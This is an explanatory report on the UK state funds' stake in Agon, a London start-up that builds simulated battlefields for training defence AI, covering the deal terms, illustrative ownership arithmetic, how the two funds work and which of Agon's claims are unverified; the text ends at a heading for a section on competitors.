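# The UK Government's Investment in the Defence AI Firm Agon

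## What did the government announce, and what did it leave out?

On 23 November 2026 the British government announced that two of its investment funds had put money into Agon, a young defence company in London. Agon is building simulated battlefields where makers of military drones and other machines can train and test the AI that runs them. One of the funds, the Sovereign AI Fund, backs AI start-ups with a base in Britain. The other, the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), looks for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or security uses. Simulation software is an example, because much the same program can model a warehouse robot or a drone attack.

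The government announced the deal in *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), a press release from the Cabinet Office and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The two funds joined Agon's Series A, a young company's first large sale of shares to investors. The sale raised $70 million, valued Agon at $450 million and brought the total it has raised to $100 million.

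Ministers and the company both drew attention to the two funds investing together. *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (Wraight, 2026) quotes an NSSIF spokesperson calling it "our first investment directly alongside Sovereign AI". The word "directly" narrows the claim a little, because NSSIF buys shares in companies itself but also, according to its *What we do*, puts money into private venture funds, and the statement does not cover those indirect holdings.

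The Cabinet Office says Agon is developing the infrastructure to "train, validate and orchestrate autonomous defence systems". An autonomous system is a machine that chooses some of its own actions based on what it senses, without a person directing each step. For example, a drone that loses its radio link and finds its own way home is autonomous for at least that part of the flight, while one that a pilot steers by radio is not. Validating such a system means gathering evidence that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Orchestrating several of them means assigning and coordinating their tasks.

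Agon does this with a simulator, which is software that imitates a physical setting so that a system can be trained or tested in it. The Cabinet Office said the work might include AI tools that help defend against drone attacks and checks that an AI system still works when an adversary disrupts its communications. Much of this training currently has to happen in the real world, which the department described as time-consuming and expensive.

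### Who invested

Northzone, a venture capital firm, led the round. The lead investor in such a deal normally negotiates the price and main terms, and the other investors then decide whether to join on that basis. Agon's press release (2026) named five more firms that took part: Lakestar, XYZ, Lux Capital, Global Founders Capital and Speedinvest. All five already held shares, and Northzone apparently did too, because Agon described the five as "other" existing investors.

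Two individuals also bought shares. David Helgason, Agon's chairman, increased his existing stake. He is the founder of Unity Technologies, whose software many studios use to build video games. Roelof Botha, who used to run the American venture firm Sequoia Capital and sits on the boards of SpaceX and Unity, invested in Agon for the first time, as did the two government funds.

At least ten investors joined the $70 million round, and Agon has not said how much each contributed. The earlier $30 million came from a seed round that Agon closed the same year. The company became publicly known only in late July, when Tech.eu's *British defence startup Agon creating virtual battlefields launches raising 30m* (2026) covered its launch, about four months before the new round priced it at $450 million. According to Fox and Lion's *UK defence startup Agon raises $70 million Series A* (2026), Agon plans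 to spend the new money on engineers and researchers, its platform and AI models, and more work with industry and government customers.

### What share of Agon did $70 million buy?

A company that raises money in this way usually creates new shares and sells them. Existing owners keep their shares, but each ends up with a smaller fraction of the company.

Suppose, with invented share numbers, that Agon had 38 million shares before the round and the investors agreed to pay $10 for each new one. That price valued the existing shares at $380 million. Agon then sold 7 million new shares for $70 million. It now has 45 million shares, worth $450 million at the same price, and the buyers hold 15.6% of them. Someone who owned 10% of the company before the round and bought no new shares now owns 8.4%.

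This example treats the $450 million as a "post-money" valuation, which includes the new cash. If it was instead a "pre-money" valuation, which excludes that cash, Agon was worth $520 million after the investment, and the $70 million bought 13.5% of the company.

Which of the two applies is not public. The Cabinet Office wrote only that the round valued Agon at $450 million. The German version of Agon's release put the valuation "now" at $450 million, and the English version, *Agon raises $70 million in Series A round* (2026), described the round as "valuing the company" at that sum. The word "now" weakly suggests a post-money valuation, since it describes the company after the sale. Reports of other defence deals have specified the type of valuation. For example, when the American turret maker Allen Control Systems raised $200 million in June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a "$2.2 billion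 post-money valuation".

If all the money went on new shares at a single price, investors in the round bought between 13.5% and 15.6% of Agon. Such terms are normal for a Series A, but neither the government nor the company has confirmed them.

The $450 million valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. A handful of investors agreed to that share price for roughly a seventh of the company. Nobody has offered $450 million for all of Agon, and the figure is not an estimate of what the company would fetch in a sale.

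### How much of the money was public?

The government has not said how much it invested in Agon. Business Quarter's *UK funds join Agon's $70m defence round* (2026) pointed out that the $70 million is the full round, including private venture capital, and that each fund's contribution is undisclosed. Anyone reading quickly can easily mistake "UK funds join $70m round" for "UK invests $70m".

The government's silence on the amount follows a standing policy. In April 2026 the Sovereign AI Fund invested in Ineffable Intelligence, a London AI company led by the researcher David Silver. In a note to the announcement, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, officials wrote that the fund does not comment on specific figures because they are commercially sensitive. They said typical investments would be worth around £1 million to £10 million, "though every company's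 circumstances will be different". Wraight reported the same range for Agon and the same reason for not disclosing the figure.

The usual range does at least allow an illustration. The site that carried Wraight's story quoted the pound at $1.306 that day. At that rate £1 million is about $1.3 million, and £10 million is about $13.1 million. Divided by $450 million, those sums come to roughly 0.3% and 2.9% of the company. **This is arithmetic from a typical cheque size. It is not a reported stake.**

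Other accounts of the fund would change the result. In April its cheques were generally between £5 million and £10 million, according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed "Craig David would blush at"* (2026), which would raise the bottom of the range to about 1.5%. The business network Boardwave (2026) put the cap on the fund's equity investments at £20 million, well above the usual maximum.

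| If the Sovereign AI Fund paid | In dollars | Share of Agon if $450m includes the new money | Share if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | $1.3 million | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| £5 million | $6.5 million | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| £10 million | $13.1 million | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| £20 million | $26.1 million | 5.8% | 5.0% |

*Illustrative calculations at $1.306 to the pound. The actual payment is not public.*

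NSSIF's money would come on top of this. Nobody has reported how much it invested, but if it also paid £10 million, the two funds together would be in the bottom row.

Whatever the two funds paid, together they must own less than 15.6% of Agon, and probably much less, unless they also bought shares from existing owners. Both were new investors, so the rest of their Agon shares must have come from this round, which included at least eight other investors. A minority stake like this is too small to control the company, and it is what NSSIF normally aims for. NSSIF's *Investment Pathways* describes direct investment as "taking minority stakes in companies through syndicated rounds", in which several investors buy together.

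### What else is unpublished

The percentage is only part of what an investor gets. Investors in a Series A usually sign a shareholders' agreement as well, and this can give a small holder rights well beyond its share of the votes, or hardly any. In announcing the deal, neither the government nor Agon set out:

- what each fund paid, and what percentage each now holds;
- which class of shares they bought, since investors in young companies often take preferred shares, which pay out ahead of ordinary ones if someone buys the company;
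- whether either fund can appoint a director, or send an observer to board meetings;
- whether either can veto particular decisions, such as a takeover, a move abroad or the licensing of the technology to a foreign customer;
- whether Agon promised to keep its headquarters, staff or intellectual property in Britain, and for how long;
- whether the funds can buy into later rounds to stop their percentage shrinking (a 2.9% holding falls to about 2.5% if the company next sells new shares amounting to 15% of the enlarged total);
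- whether British forces have any right to use what Agon builds.

Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) says that, besides cash, the fund offers its companies free time on public supercomputers, fast-tracked visas for research staff and a route into public procurement. The announcement does not make clear whether Agon receives any of these.

Sovereign AI says it invests on "market terms", and NSSIF says it invests on "commercial terms". This probably means that each fund gets roughly what a private investor would get for a similar amount, and a private investor with 1% or 2% of a company does not usually sit on its board. *Product summaries*, from the National Wealth Fund, another state investor, rules out controlling positions for that fund and reserves the use of directors and observers for cases where the size of its shareholding justifies them. If the two funds in Agon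 follow a similar rule, a small investment would suggest few formal rights. But that is an inference from another institution's practice, and a government with a security interest in a company might well have asked for more.

The government has published one requirement on location. Wraight reported its statement that every start-up Sovereign AI supports must have a meaningful UK presence, through its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large share of its staff. Any one of these is enough, and Agon, which is based in London, seems to pass easily. However, the requirement is a test for receiving support, and the government has not said what happens if a company takes the money and later moves.

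NSSIF invests directly through a company called British Technology Investments Ltd, according to the British Business Bank's *Co-investing in advanced technologies*. Its Agon shares will therefore probably appear on the shareholder register under that company's name rather than NSSIF's own.

This secrecy is normal for a venture deal, as private investors seldom publish their agreements. Disclosing the size of an investment could also weaken the fund's position in its next negotiation, which is presumably what officials mean by commercial sensitivity. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the sums, but it is harder to see how it covers a board seat or a promise to stay in Britain, neither of which is an "investment figure". The unpublished terms are also the most relevant to the reasons ministers gave for investing.

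### The reasons ministers gave

Those reasons were partly military and partly economic. Narayan said that AI is changing how wars are fought, from the use of drones to how fast soldiers can interpret information, and that Britain needs "sovereign defence AI capabilities" in response. Will Bushby, an investor at Sovereign AI, said that defence AI is "too important to leave to others". Narayan also argued that Britain is well placed to lead on making the technology reliable and trustworthy, and that Agon would contribute to defence AI "built in the right way". The Cabinet Office also cited skilled jobs, economic returns for British workers, and less dependence on overseas infrastructure.

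Much of this argument depends on the word "sovereign", which people use in more than one sense. In the strict sense, a sovereign capability is one that a state can use, change and maintain without another state's permission. Ministers have also used the word more loosely. When a House of Commons committee asked the government to define sovereign AI capability, Kendall (2025), replying as technology secretary, wrote that it was about ensuring that Britain has "what it needs to become a global leader in AI", and listed domestic infrastructure and support for promising companies. Her definition does not mention permission or control. Sovereign AI uses the term "strategic control", which is closer to the strict sense, but it also holds that Britain need not be self-sufficient in every layer of the technology.

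Agon's founders apply the word "sovereign" to Europe rather than to Britain alone. Tristam Constant, the chief executive and a former British Army officer, said the company exists to build sovereign infrastructure and AI models "in Europe, for Europe". His co-founder, Junaid Hussain, who also co-founded the defence company Cambridge Aerospace, said that Europe "cannot afford to outsource" the AI on which its security will depend. In the same press release, the Cabinet Office wrote of "anchoring these critical capabilities on home soil", meaning Britain.

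## How do the two government funds work?

The two funds that invested in Agon have different purposes. NSSIF, set up in 2018, looks for technology that the armed forces and security agencies could use. The Sovereign AI Fund opened in April 2026 and tries to get promising AI companies to stay in Britain, whatever they make. The first companies it supported included one that studies brain diseases and another that writes software for computer chips.

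### The Sovereign AI Fund

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched the fund on 16 April 2026 at the London headquarters of Wayve, which develops self-driving cars. In its launch release, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, the government called the fund a £500 million bet on British founders. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026), described it as part of a £2.5 billion package for AI and quantum computing.

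The government wants the fund to keep more people and companies in Britain. EMEA Finance reported that fewer than half of Britain's top AI academics stay in the country, and that many founders leave for the US once their company reaches a certain size (*The UK government bets big on AI*). Sovereign AI promises in its mission statement, *Building Britain's AI Future*, to invest early, alongside private investors, and to provide help that a private fund cannot.

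It is not clear how much of the £500 million is for buying shares. At the launch, the government mentioned a £282 million offer to support research and development at AI start-ups, but did not say whether this comes out of the £500 million. If it does, £218 million remains for everything else, enough for about 22 investments at the usual maximum of £10 million. If it does not, and the whole £500 million is for shares, the fund could make 50 investments of that size.

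The maximum is also somewhat uncertain. The fund's home page, *Backing British AI Startups*, gives £10 million, but the page's summary for search engines gives £20 million. That summary may be the source of the higher cap reported by Boardwave.

### Who runs the fund, and who decides?

James Wise, a partner at the London venture firm Balderton Capital, chairs Sovereign AI. He runs it with Joséphine Kant, its head of ventures, who used to work at the American start-up investor Y Combinator. Because Balderton invests in the same market, the fund may sometimes consider a company in which Balderton holds or wants shares. Public bodies normally deal with such conflicts of interest by having the person step aside from the decision.

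At the launch, which Tech.eu covered, Wise described two tests for an investment. The fund must believe the company is a national priority, and the company "must have the potential to be a huge commercial success". A defence company can easily pass the first test and fail the second, for example if it makes something valuable that only the British army would buy. A company that sells to many European forces, as Agon hopes to, has a better chance of passing both.

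Some venture capitalists had predicted that a state fund would be slow. Wise responded by describing a recent deal in which his team met the founders on a Monday, did due diligence on the Tuesday, decided on the Wednesday and took the founders out to celebrate on the Thursday. Due diligence means checking a company's finances, ownership and technology before investing. One day is very little time for this, even with a small company, though other investors may have already done some of the checks. Wise was trying to rebut his critics, so he probably chose one of the fund's quickest decisions.

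He does not say who gives final approval when the fund buys shares, or whether a minister can approve or block a deal. The procedure is clearer for grants from Sovereign AI's separate Strategic Assets programme, which pays for datasets and laboratory equipment. An application must score at least four out of five on every criterion in the second stage. An investment committee then scores its strategic fit and makes the final decision. The same committee may well approve share purchases, but that is a guess based on its name.

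Responsibility for the fund has moved within government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) handled the launch in April. By November the Cabinet Office was announcing the investments, together with Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, or with other departments.

Agon passes the fund's test of UK presence, which allows companies to have large operations abroad. Odyssey, one of the first start-ups to receive computing time from the fund, has British founders who run a research team in the UK alongside operations in California. Some of the fund's other schemes have stricter rules. To get computing time, a company must show substantive AI research and development in Britain, and to bid for the fund's government contracts, it must be registered in the UK and building its AI there.

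### What a company can get besides money

Private investors can match a £10 million cheque, so Sovereign AI promotes the rest of its offer heavily.

**Computing time.** The fund can give a start-up as many as 1 million GPU hours on national supercomputers, including Isambard and Dawn. A GPU hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the kind of chip companies use to train most AI models. A million GPU hours would run 1,000 of these chips continuously for about six weeks. At an illustrative price of £2 an hour, that would be worth £2 million, twice the fund's smallest usual investment.

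In *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), Sovereign AI reported more than 200 applications for a total of over 67 million hours of computing time, an average of roughly 335,000 each, and announced that it would double the amount available to start-ups. It judges applicants on their strategic relevance, technical quality, growth prospects and real need for computing. Its priority areas include "dual-use systems", which should help a company like Agon. However, *Offer Beyond Investment*, the fund's guide to these schemes, lists the latest application round as closed. It is unclear whether a company in which the fund already owns shares has to wait for the next round.

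The government promised every company receiving investment visa decisions within one working day and an initial ten free visas for research staff. Under a related scheme, Sovereign AI repays application fees, the health service surcharge that migrants pay, and the charge that employers pay to sponsor skilled workers. The scheme covers only research and development jobs in Britain, so Agon could not use it to staff its Berlin office. Foreign recruits to a defence company may also need security clearance, which is separate from a visa, before they can see classified material.

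**Government contracts.** The fund also helps companies sell to the state. *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (HM Treasury, 2026) announced a scheme under which public bodies set a problem and pay start-ups and other small companies to develop an answer. While planning the scheme, officials expected contracts to be worth up to £5 million each and last 12 to 24 months, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund*. At that size, £100 million would pay for at least 20 projects between 2026 and 2030.

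One of the first four problems came from defence and requires AI that can run on vehicles and other equipment in the field, or with soldiers on foot in close combat, where the connection to a data centre may fail. Agon's simulator would fit this only indirectly, since it is for training and testing such AI before it is used in the field. Suppliers keep the intellectual property in what they develop, which makes the scheme more attractive to companies but means the government does not own the technology it has paid for.

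**Data and equipment.** The Strategic Assets programme is probably the least useful part of the offer for Agon. The datasets the fund pays for are meant to be open to other founders and companies that need them. This suits biology better than defence, where useful data on how drones behave under jamming, for example, could also help an enemy. The first round of applications has closed.

### From Callosum to Fractile

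The fund made its first investment, an undisclosed sum, in Callosum, a London company founded by two Cambridge PhDs. Callosum's software lets different kinds of chip work together on the same AI task. Later that month, the fund invested in Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's company.

Six other start-ups received supercomputer time at the launch. In return, some of them gave the fund a right of first refusal, which is the right to be offered an investment before other investors are. The fund pays nothing until it chooses to use this right, so a company can receive public help long before the state owns any of it.

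| Company | What it is developing |
|---|---|
| Prima Mente | AI models of biology, for research into brain diseases |
| Cosine | Coding agents for defence, security and regulated industries |
| Cursive | AI agents that keep learning as people use them |
| Doubleword | Software for running AI models on a customer's own systems |
| Twig Bio | AI that designs microbes for manufacturing |
| Odyssey | AI models that learn how the physical world behaves |

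Two of the six companies were already close to Agon's field. Cosine's system can run entirely inside a customer's own network, which matters for secret work. In the launch release, the government said Odyssey's models had significant uses in "defence, autonomous systems and simulation". So the fund had an interest in simulated worlds for military use seven months before it invested in Agon. If Odyssey and Agon both succeed, the fund may have helped two competitors.

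Fractile, which designs AI chips in Bristol and London, was a very different investment. The Cabinet Office announced on 11 November, in *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), that the fund had joined a round of more than £500 million that valued Fractile at over £5 billion. This was a Series C, normally a company's third large sale of shares, whereas Tech.eu had reported that the fund usually invested in seed rounds and Series A. The private investors included Lightspeed, Redpoint and CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company.

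The fund can buy only a small share of a company that has already grown. At Fractile's valuation of £5 billion, a £10 million investment buys 0.2% of the shares, and even the fund's entire original £500 million would have bought only a tenth of the company. In Agon, which the market valued at about £345 million, £10 million would buy nearly 3%. Critics have also said the fund is small compared with the billions that American AI companies raise. Wise replied that a modest investment can change the course of a young company, and that his team could introduce founders to larger investors when they needed more money.

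One of those larger investors is the British Business Bank, the government's economic development bank, which joined the Fractile round too. The Agon deal, 12 days later, was the second time that month Sovereign AI had invested alongside another public investor.

The two announcements also share much of their text. In both, the Cabinet Office promised to strengthen "sovereign capabilities" and reduce reliance on overseas technology, and wrote of "anchoring these critical capabilities on home soil". The repetition suggests that this is the department's standard wording for the fund's investments, so it is weak evidence that Agon itself promised to stay in Britain.

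### How much did the October Budget add?

The government has given two figures for how much the October 2026 Budget added to the fund. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, four days before the Budget, gave £60 million, as did Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) on Budget day. But when the Cabinet Office announced the Agon deal on 23 November, it said the Chancellor had announced an additional £140 million at the Budget.

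The fund's home page is more consistent with the larger figure, £140 million. An earlier version gave the fund's size as £500 million, and by early December the page listed "£600M+". An increase of £140 million would bring the total to £640 million, but £60 million would bring it to only £560 million.

The £60 million and £140 million figures may not conflict. The Treasury tied its £60 million to the fund's ability to "invest directly" in companies, while the Cabinet Office described £140 million more loosely as "backing" for the fund. The other £80 million could be for computing time or contracts. The government could also have raised the sum late and the Budget-day report repeated an earlier figure, since Koopman noted that ministers had previewed much of the package. None of these sources explains the gap. The £140 million is the more recent official figure, and it is safer to treat it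 as support for the fund as a whole than as money for buying shares.

The difference will matter more to Agon later. If the fund owned 2.9% of Agon and the company then raised £500 million in one round, as Fractile did, the fund would have to invest £14.5 million to keep its stake at 2.9%. That is more than the usual maximum for a whole investment.

The Budget also gave the fund a new investment area, Physical and Industrial AI. Wraight reported that it covers robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing. Before this, Sovereign AI had five priority areas: computing, foundation models (large AI models that developers adapt to many tasks), health, scientific discovery, and "Trust, Safety & Assurance".

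Agon could have qualified under the last of these, because the fund described it as covering the testing of AI in fields that include defence. The new area more obviously fits a company that works on autonomous machines. The government announced the Agon investment less than four weeks after the Budget but did not say that the new money paid for it, and the fund could have made an investment of its usual size without that money.

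### NSSIF

The government announced NSSIF in the 2017 Budget and started it in 2018 with an £85 million programme, about a sixth of what the Sovereign AI Fund began with. The £85 million figure does not show how large NSSIF is today.

In its *National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, the British Business Bank calls NSSIF the government's "corporate venturing arm". In corporate venturing, a large company buys shares in start-ups whose products it might want to use. A carmaker, for example, might invest in a battery company partly for profit and partly to see new batteries before its rivals do. NSSIF makes this kind of investment for the armed forces and security agencies.

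The government and the British Business Bank set up NSSIF jointly, and the fund describes itself as a partnership between the national security and defence community and DSIT. The people who know what the security services need and those who know how to run an investment are therefore spread across more than one organisation.

NSSIF buys shares directly in companies where it sees "a strong strategic case". It also invests through private venture funds, which lets it support many more start-ups than it could assess itself and learn about the market, but the fund managers decide which companies to back. NSSIF invested directly in Agon, so it must have seen a strategic reason to own shares in the company.

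NSSIF's direct investments appear to be small. Its direct equity reportedly came to £8.6 million in 2024-25, less than the Sovereign AI Fund may put into a single company.

Besides buying shares, NSSIF pays companies to develop their technology with the government users who might buy it. A company tries its product on a real problem, the users tell it what does not work, and it changes the product. The company earns revenue without giving up shares, and officials find out whether the technology is useful before they commit to a larger purchase. NSSIF also does market research, which it says helps hundreds of policymakers a year.

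This arrangement addresses a common difficulty for defence start-ups, which often cannot find out what the armed forces need because the details are secret or no single person is responsible for them. In *About us*, NSSIF writes that it forms long-term partnerships where there is "clear demand" from security and defence users. If it applied that rule to Agon, somebody in those organisations has probably expressed interest in simulated training or testing. The announcement did not identify such a user, though, and interest may not lead to an order.

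NSSIF's remit is dual-use technology, but everything the Cabinet Office mentioned when it announced the Agon deal was military. The case for civilian use presumably rests on the wider market for simulators.

### The two funds compared

| | Sovereign AI Fund | NSSIF |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Build leading AI companies and keep them in Britain | Bring dual-use technology into defence and national security |
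| **Stage** | Pre-seed to growth; usually seed and Series A | Seed and early growth |
| **Cheque size** | Usually £1 million to £10 million | Its *What we do* gives no amount |
| **Government users** | Public bodies of many kinds, which set problems for companies to solve | Defence and security bodies, which work with companies on paid development |
| **Accountability** | DSIT at launch; the Cabinet Office and the AI minister by November 2026 | A partnership of the security community and DSIT, set up jointly with the British Business Bank |

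The two funds can easily have different goals for the same company. Sovereign AI's investment succeeds if Agon becomes a large business that stays in Britain, even if most of its customers are abroad, while NSSIF's succeeds if British forces or agencies get a tool they need, even if Agon stays small. These goals are compatible while the company is young and needs money, staff and a first customer. They could conflict if Agon had to choose between making a special version for a British user and a more general product for export.

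Outsiders will find it hard to judge either fund by its results, because they can't work out whether a shareholding made a profit without knowing what it cost. Profit would also be an incomplete measure of NSSIF, since a technology that protects soldiers may be worth having even if the shares lose money. A better test would be how many of the products NSSIF supported are now in regular use, but its description of its work doesn't include that number.

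### What each fund could bring to Agon

Sovereign AI's clearest advantage over NSSIF is that it could offer Agon supercomputer time. Agon wants to build AI models as well as a simulator, and training a model can mean running the same simulated battle a very large number of times. A million free GPU hours would let Agon spend more of its $70 million on staff, and the fast visas would help it hire them, at least for research jobs in Britain.

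NSSIF's particular strength is its contact with users. Agon's simulator will be useful only if it reproduces the conditions that matter to the people who operate drones and defend against them. Agon can hire former soldiers, and its chief executive is one, but current operators know which weapons and jamming methods they face this year. NSSIF could pay for a trial in which these operators compare the simulator with their own experience. Sovereign AI's contract scheme might lead to something similar, but Agon would have to win a competition and fit its work to a problem that officials had already defined.

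Both kinds of help are only possibilities for now. Neither the government nor Agon mentioned a development contract or a trial with British forces when they announced the investment. The funds also have little power to provide a large, lasting order, which is usually what a defence company needs most in the end. The Ministry of Defence and the armed forces decide on such orders under their own budgets and buying rules.

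## What is Agon building, and how much of it has been shown?

Agon would need a finished product to win a lasting order from the Ministry of Defence, and in early December 2026 the company was about eleven months old. Its chief executive says the simulator now exists, but Agon has not named a customer or published a test result. Outsiders therefore have to judge the company mostly by its founders, its investors and its own descriptions.

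### The founders and the first $30 million

According to *UK defence startup Agon raises $70M to simulate the battlefield* (Stanciuc, 2026), Tristam Constant and Junaid Hussain started Agon in January. Constant spent 13 years in the British Army. He was then a senior director for Europe at Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons, and later ran the European defence business of Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software. Hussain co-founded Cambridge Aerospace, a British anti-missile company that investors valued at $3.4 billion in August, and Iconic, an AI gaming company backed by Google.

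The chairman, David Helgason, also comes from gaming. A game engine like the one his company Unity sells draws a three-dimensional world and calculates how things in it move and collide, as a battlefield simulator must. Unlike a game, which only has to look convincing, a drone simulator also has to get radio signals, sensors and wind roughly right. According to Defence Online, Agon's team includes people from Havok, which makes physics software for games, and from defence companies such as Helsing and Palantir. The Next Web's *Ex-Anduril founders raise $30mn to build Europe’s synthetic battlefield for defence AI* described Agon as Helgason's first chairmanship of a defence company.

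When Agon launched in July, it disclosed two rounds of funding. Lakestar, 201 Ventures, D3 and several individuals, including Helgason, invested $7 million in the pre-seed round, the first a start-up raises from outside investors. XYZ, Lux Capital and Northzone then joined them in a $23 million seed round. Klaus Hommels, the founder of Lakestar, joined the board. Lunden (2026), in *Agon emerges from stealth with $30M to build AI training models*, reported that Bessemer Venture Partners was also a backer, but the firm was not on the list of investors that Agon published in November.

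Invest in Berlin's *Agon Raises $30M for Military AI Simulation Platform* (2026) reported that Hussain called Agon's Berlin office a deliberate choice and a bet on building there with European capital. Some of the capital is American, since XYZ and Lux Capital are US firms. Agon may also have chosen Berlin to make recruitment easier, as people in the industry told Lunden that it had been trying to hire staff away from other defence companies in Germany.

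### The product, as Agon describes it

Agon calls its product a "synthetic battle arena". The software that runs it is called the Agon Engine. A drone maker would connect the AI that controls its drone and send it on simulated missions under different conditions each time. Nexithon Technologies' *Agon Raised $70M to Sell Defence AI a Place to Fail* (2026), a commentary on a company blog, listed mass drone attacks, jammed communications and unreliable navigation among the scenarios.

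The simulated opponents are supposed to adapt. If attackers always came from the north, a system for shooting down drones could score well by watching only the north, then fail the first time an enemy came from another direction. An adaptive opponent would exploit that gap by attacking from the south. Defence Online wrote that Agon draws its opponents from "live conflict intelligence". This presumably includes information from Ukraine, but the company has not explained who supplies the intelligence or how current it is.

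Agon also wants officials to use the arena when they decide what to buy. In July it promised them "reproducible evidence", meaning results that others can get by rerunning the same test. A ministry choosing between three interceptors could, for example, test all three against the same thousand attacks. It could not do that in a live trial, because the weather changes and the target drones get destroyed.

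The company's main argument for all this is that military AI lacks training data. The Next Web described the data as scarce, often classified, and spread across countries that are reluctant to share it. This is one reason so many defence companies go to Ukraine, where they can collect data from real fighting. To recognise enemy drones, an AI model needs thousands of pictures of them in different light and weather. But Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* explained that battlefield footage is often too sensitive to move and takes too long to label by hand. In a simulator, the software already has each drone's position, so it can label the pictures automatically.

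Agon's arena is one of several possible answers to this shortage. Scaleout and AI Verse, the two companies in the Defence Blog report, combine artificial images with federated learning. In federated learning, each site trains a model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model, so the footage can stay on the base.

### From the gym to the athletes

In November Agon announced a larger ambition, to train foundation models in its simulator. "We have built the gym. Now, we're going to start training athletes," Constant told the trade publication Tectonic, as quoted in Fox and Lion's *Agon raises $70m Series A for European defence AI lab* (2026). Constant told Bloomberg that the company would become "Europe's defence AI lab" and that this would be expensive.

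It is unclear how finished the gym is. On the day the funding became public, the Cabinet Office wrote that Agon "is building" its virtual battlefield, and Business Quarter described the technology as still under development. Faisal (2026), in *Agon Raises $70 Million to Build Europe's Defence AI Lab*, reported that the company expected to launch its first products by the end of the year. Perhaps a few partners already use a working version that Agon has yet to turn into a product it can sell more widely.

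The plan to make models was not entirely new. In July, UKTN's *Agon raises £22.5m to build AI training model for defence* (2026) described infrastructure that "designs, trains and iterates dominant AI systems", which already went beyond testing. But the launch was mainly about infrastructure for other companies' weapons. Agon has not explained the change of emphasis. One likely reason is that models could bring in more money. A drone maker pays for a simulator while developing a drone, but might pay for a model in every drone it sells.

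The change could drive away some of Agon's customers. Stanciuc wrote that the company pitches itself as neutral, since it arms nobody and lets every weapons maker test its machines. If Agon starts selling control software, a company that writes its own would risk helping a competitor by using the arena, because Agon might learn from watching that company's drones fail. A manufacturer with good hardware and no AI team would probably see the change as an advantage, because it could get the simulator and the model from one supplier. Agon would also be grading models it had trained, which is a conflict of interest.

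### How the wording changed between July and November

Agon spoke openly about weapons at its launch. UKTN and Defence Online both described an arena where autonomous weapon systems, such as drones, interceptors and intelligent munitions, "learn to fight". In November the Cabinet Office instead referred to "autonomous defence systems" and gave drone defence and disrupted communications as examples.

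This does not mean that the product became more defensive, because Tech.eu had already reported in July that counter-drone weapons could practise shooting down swarms in the arena. The technology also makes defence hard to separate from attack. To train an interceptor against an intelligent swarm, Agon has to build a simulated swarm that attacks intelligently, and a drone maker could also find that simulated swarm useful.

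The difference in wording probably has more to do with who was writing. In July Agon was trying to attract customers and staff, for whom "learn to fight" is a selling point. The Cabinet Office was explaining to the public why the state had bought shares. Constant's language hardly changed. In the government's press release he spoke of an AI arms race and outperforming adversaries.

He also said there that Europe was entering "the era of agentic warfare". "Agentic" refers to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Constant used the phrase to mean the use of agents and machines that understand their surroundings, make decisions and adapt faster, and on a larger scale, than people could alone. Invest in Berlin used the same phrase in July to describe the company's goal, while Army Technology wrote of "algorithmic warfare" when it covered the launch.

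The phrase is a loose description of a product. It could apply to a missile that picks its own target, a drone that only chooses its own route, or office software that suggests plans to a commander. These need very different tests, and Constant's definition does not specify how much the machine decides without a person.

### What is documented, claimed and unknown

| Subject | Status | What is public |
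|---|---|---|
| $100 million raised in total | Documented | The company and the government both give this figure, and most of the investors are known |
| Two British state funds as shareholders | Documented | The government announced the investment but not the amount |
| A working simulator | Claimed by Agon | No public demonstration |
| Work with European makers of autonomous systems | Claimed by Agon | No partner's name |
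| Opponents based on intelligence from current wars | Claimed by Agon | No details of the source |
| Faster and cheaper than live trials | Claimed by Agon and the Cabinet Office | No figures for time or cost |
| First products by the end of 2026 | Claimed by Agon | No product names or prices |
| Revenue and value of contracts | Unknown | Nothing |
| How well simulated results match real ones | Unknown | Nothing |
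| Size and abilities of the foundation models | Unknown | Nothing |

The partnerships are the most important of these claims because they are the closest thing Agon has to evidence of demand. At the launch, the company said it was working with "design partners" and had signed initial partnerships with "operationally proven" companies. A design partner is an early user that helps shape a product, often paying little or nothing for it. "Operationally proven" describes the partner companies, whose machines have presumably served in a real conflict, and not Agon's simulator.

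Some reports made these claims sound stronger. Invest in Berlin wrote that Agon had already tested its systems with partners for six months. The company was only about six months old, so testing would have had to start almost as soon as it existed. The report may be a loose paraphrase of Constant's statement at the launch that Agon had spent six months building, finding partners and hiring.

In July Lunden found no customers in the company's announcement and little about how the product works. Agon did not offer anyone for an interview or answer her questions. Four months later Business Quarter reported that Agon still had not identified a customer or disclosed a completed deployment, and Nexithon Technologies added that Agon had not disclosed revenue or contract values. There seems to have been no public contract, demonstration or test result since then. The spending plan that Fox and Lion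 reported mentions "industry and government customers", which implies that Agon already has some, but does not name them.

This silence is only weak evidence against the company. Military customers often insist on secrecy, and few defence start-ups have a large contract in their first year. The investors may have seen private demonstrations before they put in $70 million, but investors at this stage usually bet on a team and a market. NSSIF was similarly cautious in public, praising the choice of problem by saying that Agon's approach "addresses an important challenge".

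Lunden and The Next Web suggested that the founders' other companies and former employers could be early customers. Cambridge Aerospace would be an obvious candidate, because it makes the kind of interceptor that Agon wants to train. But Hussain co-founded both companies, so a contract between them would be much weaker evidence of demand than an order from a company unconnected to him.

### Three competitors

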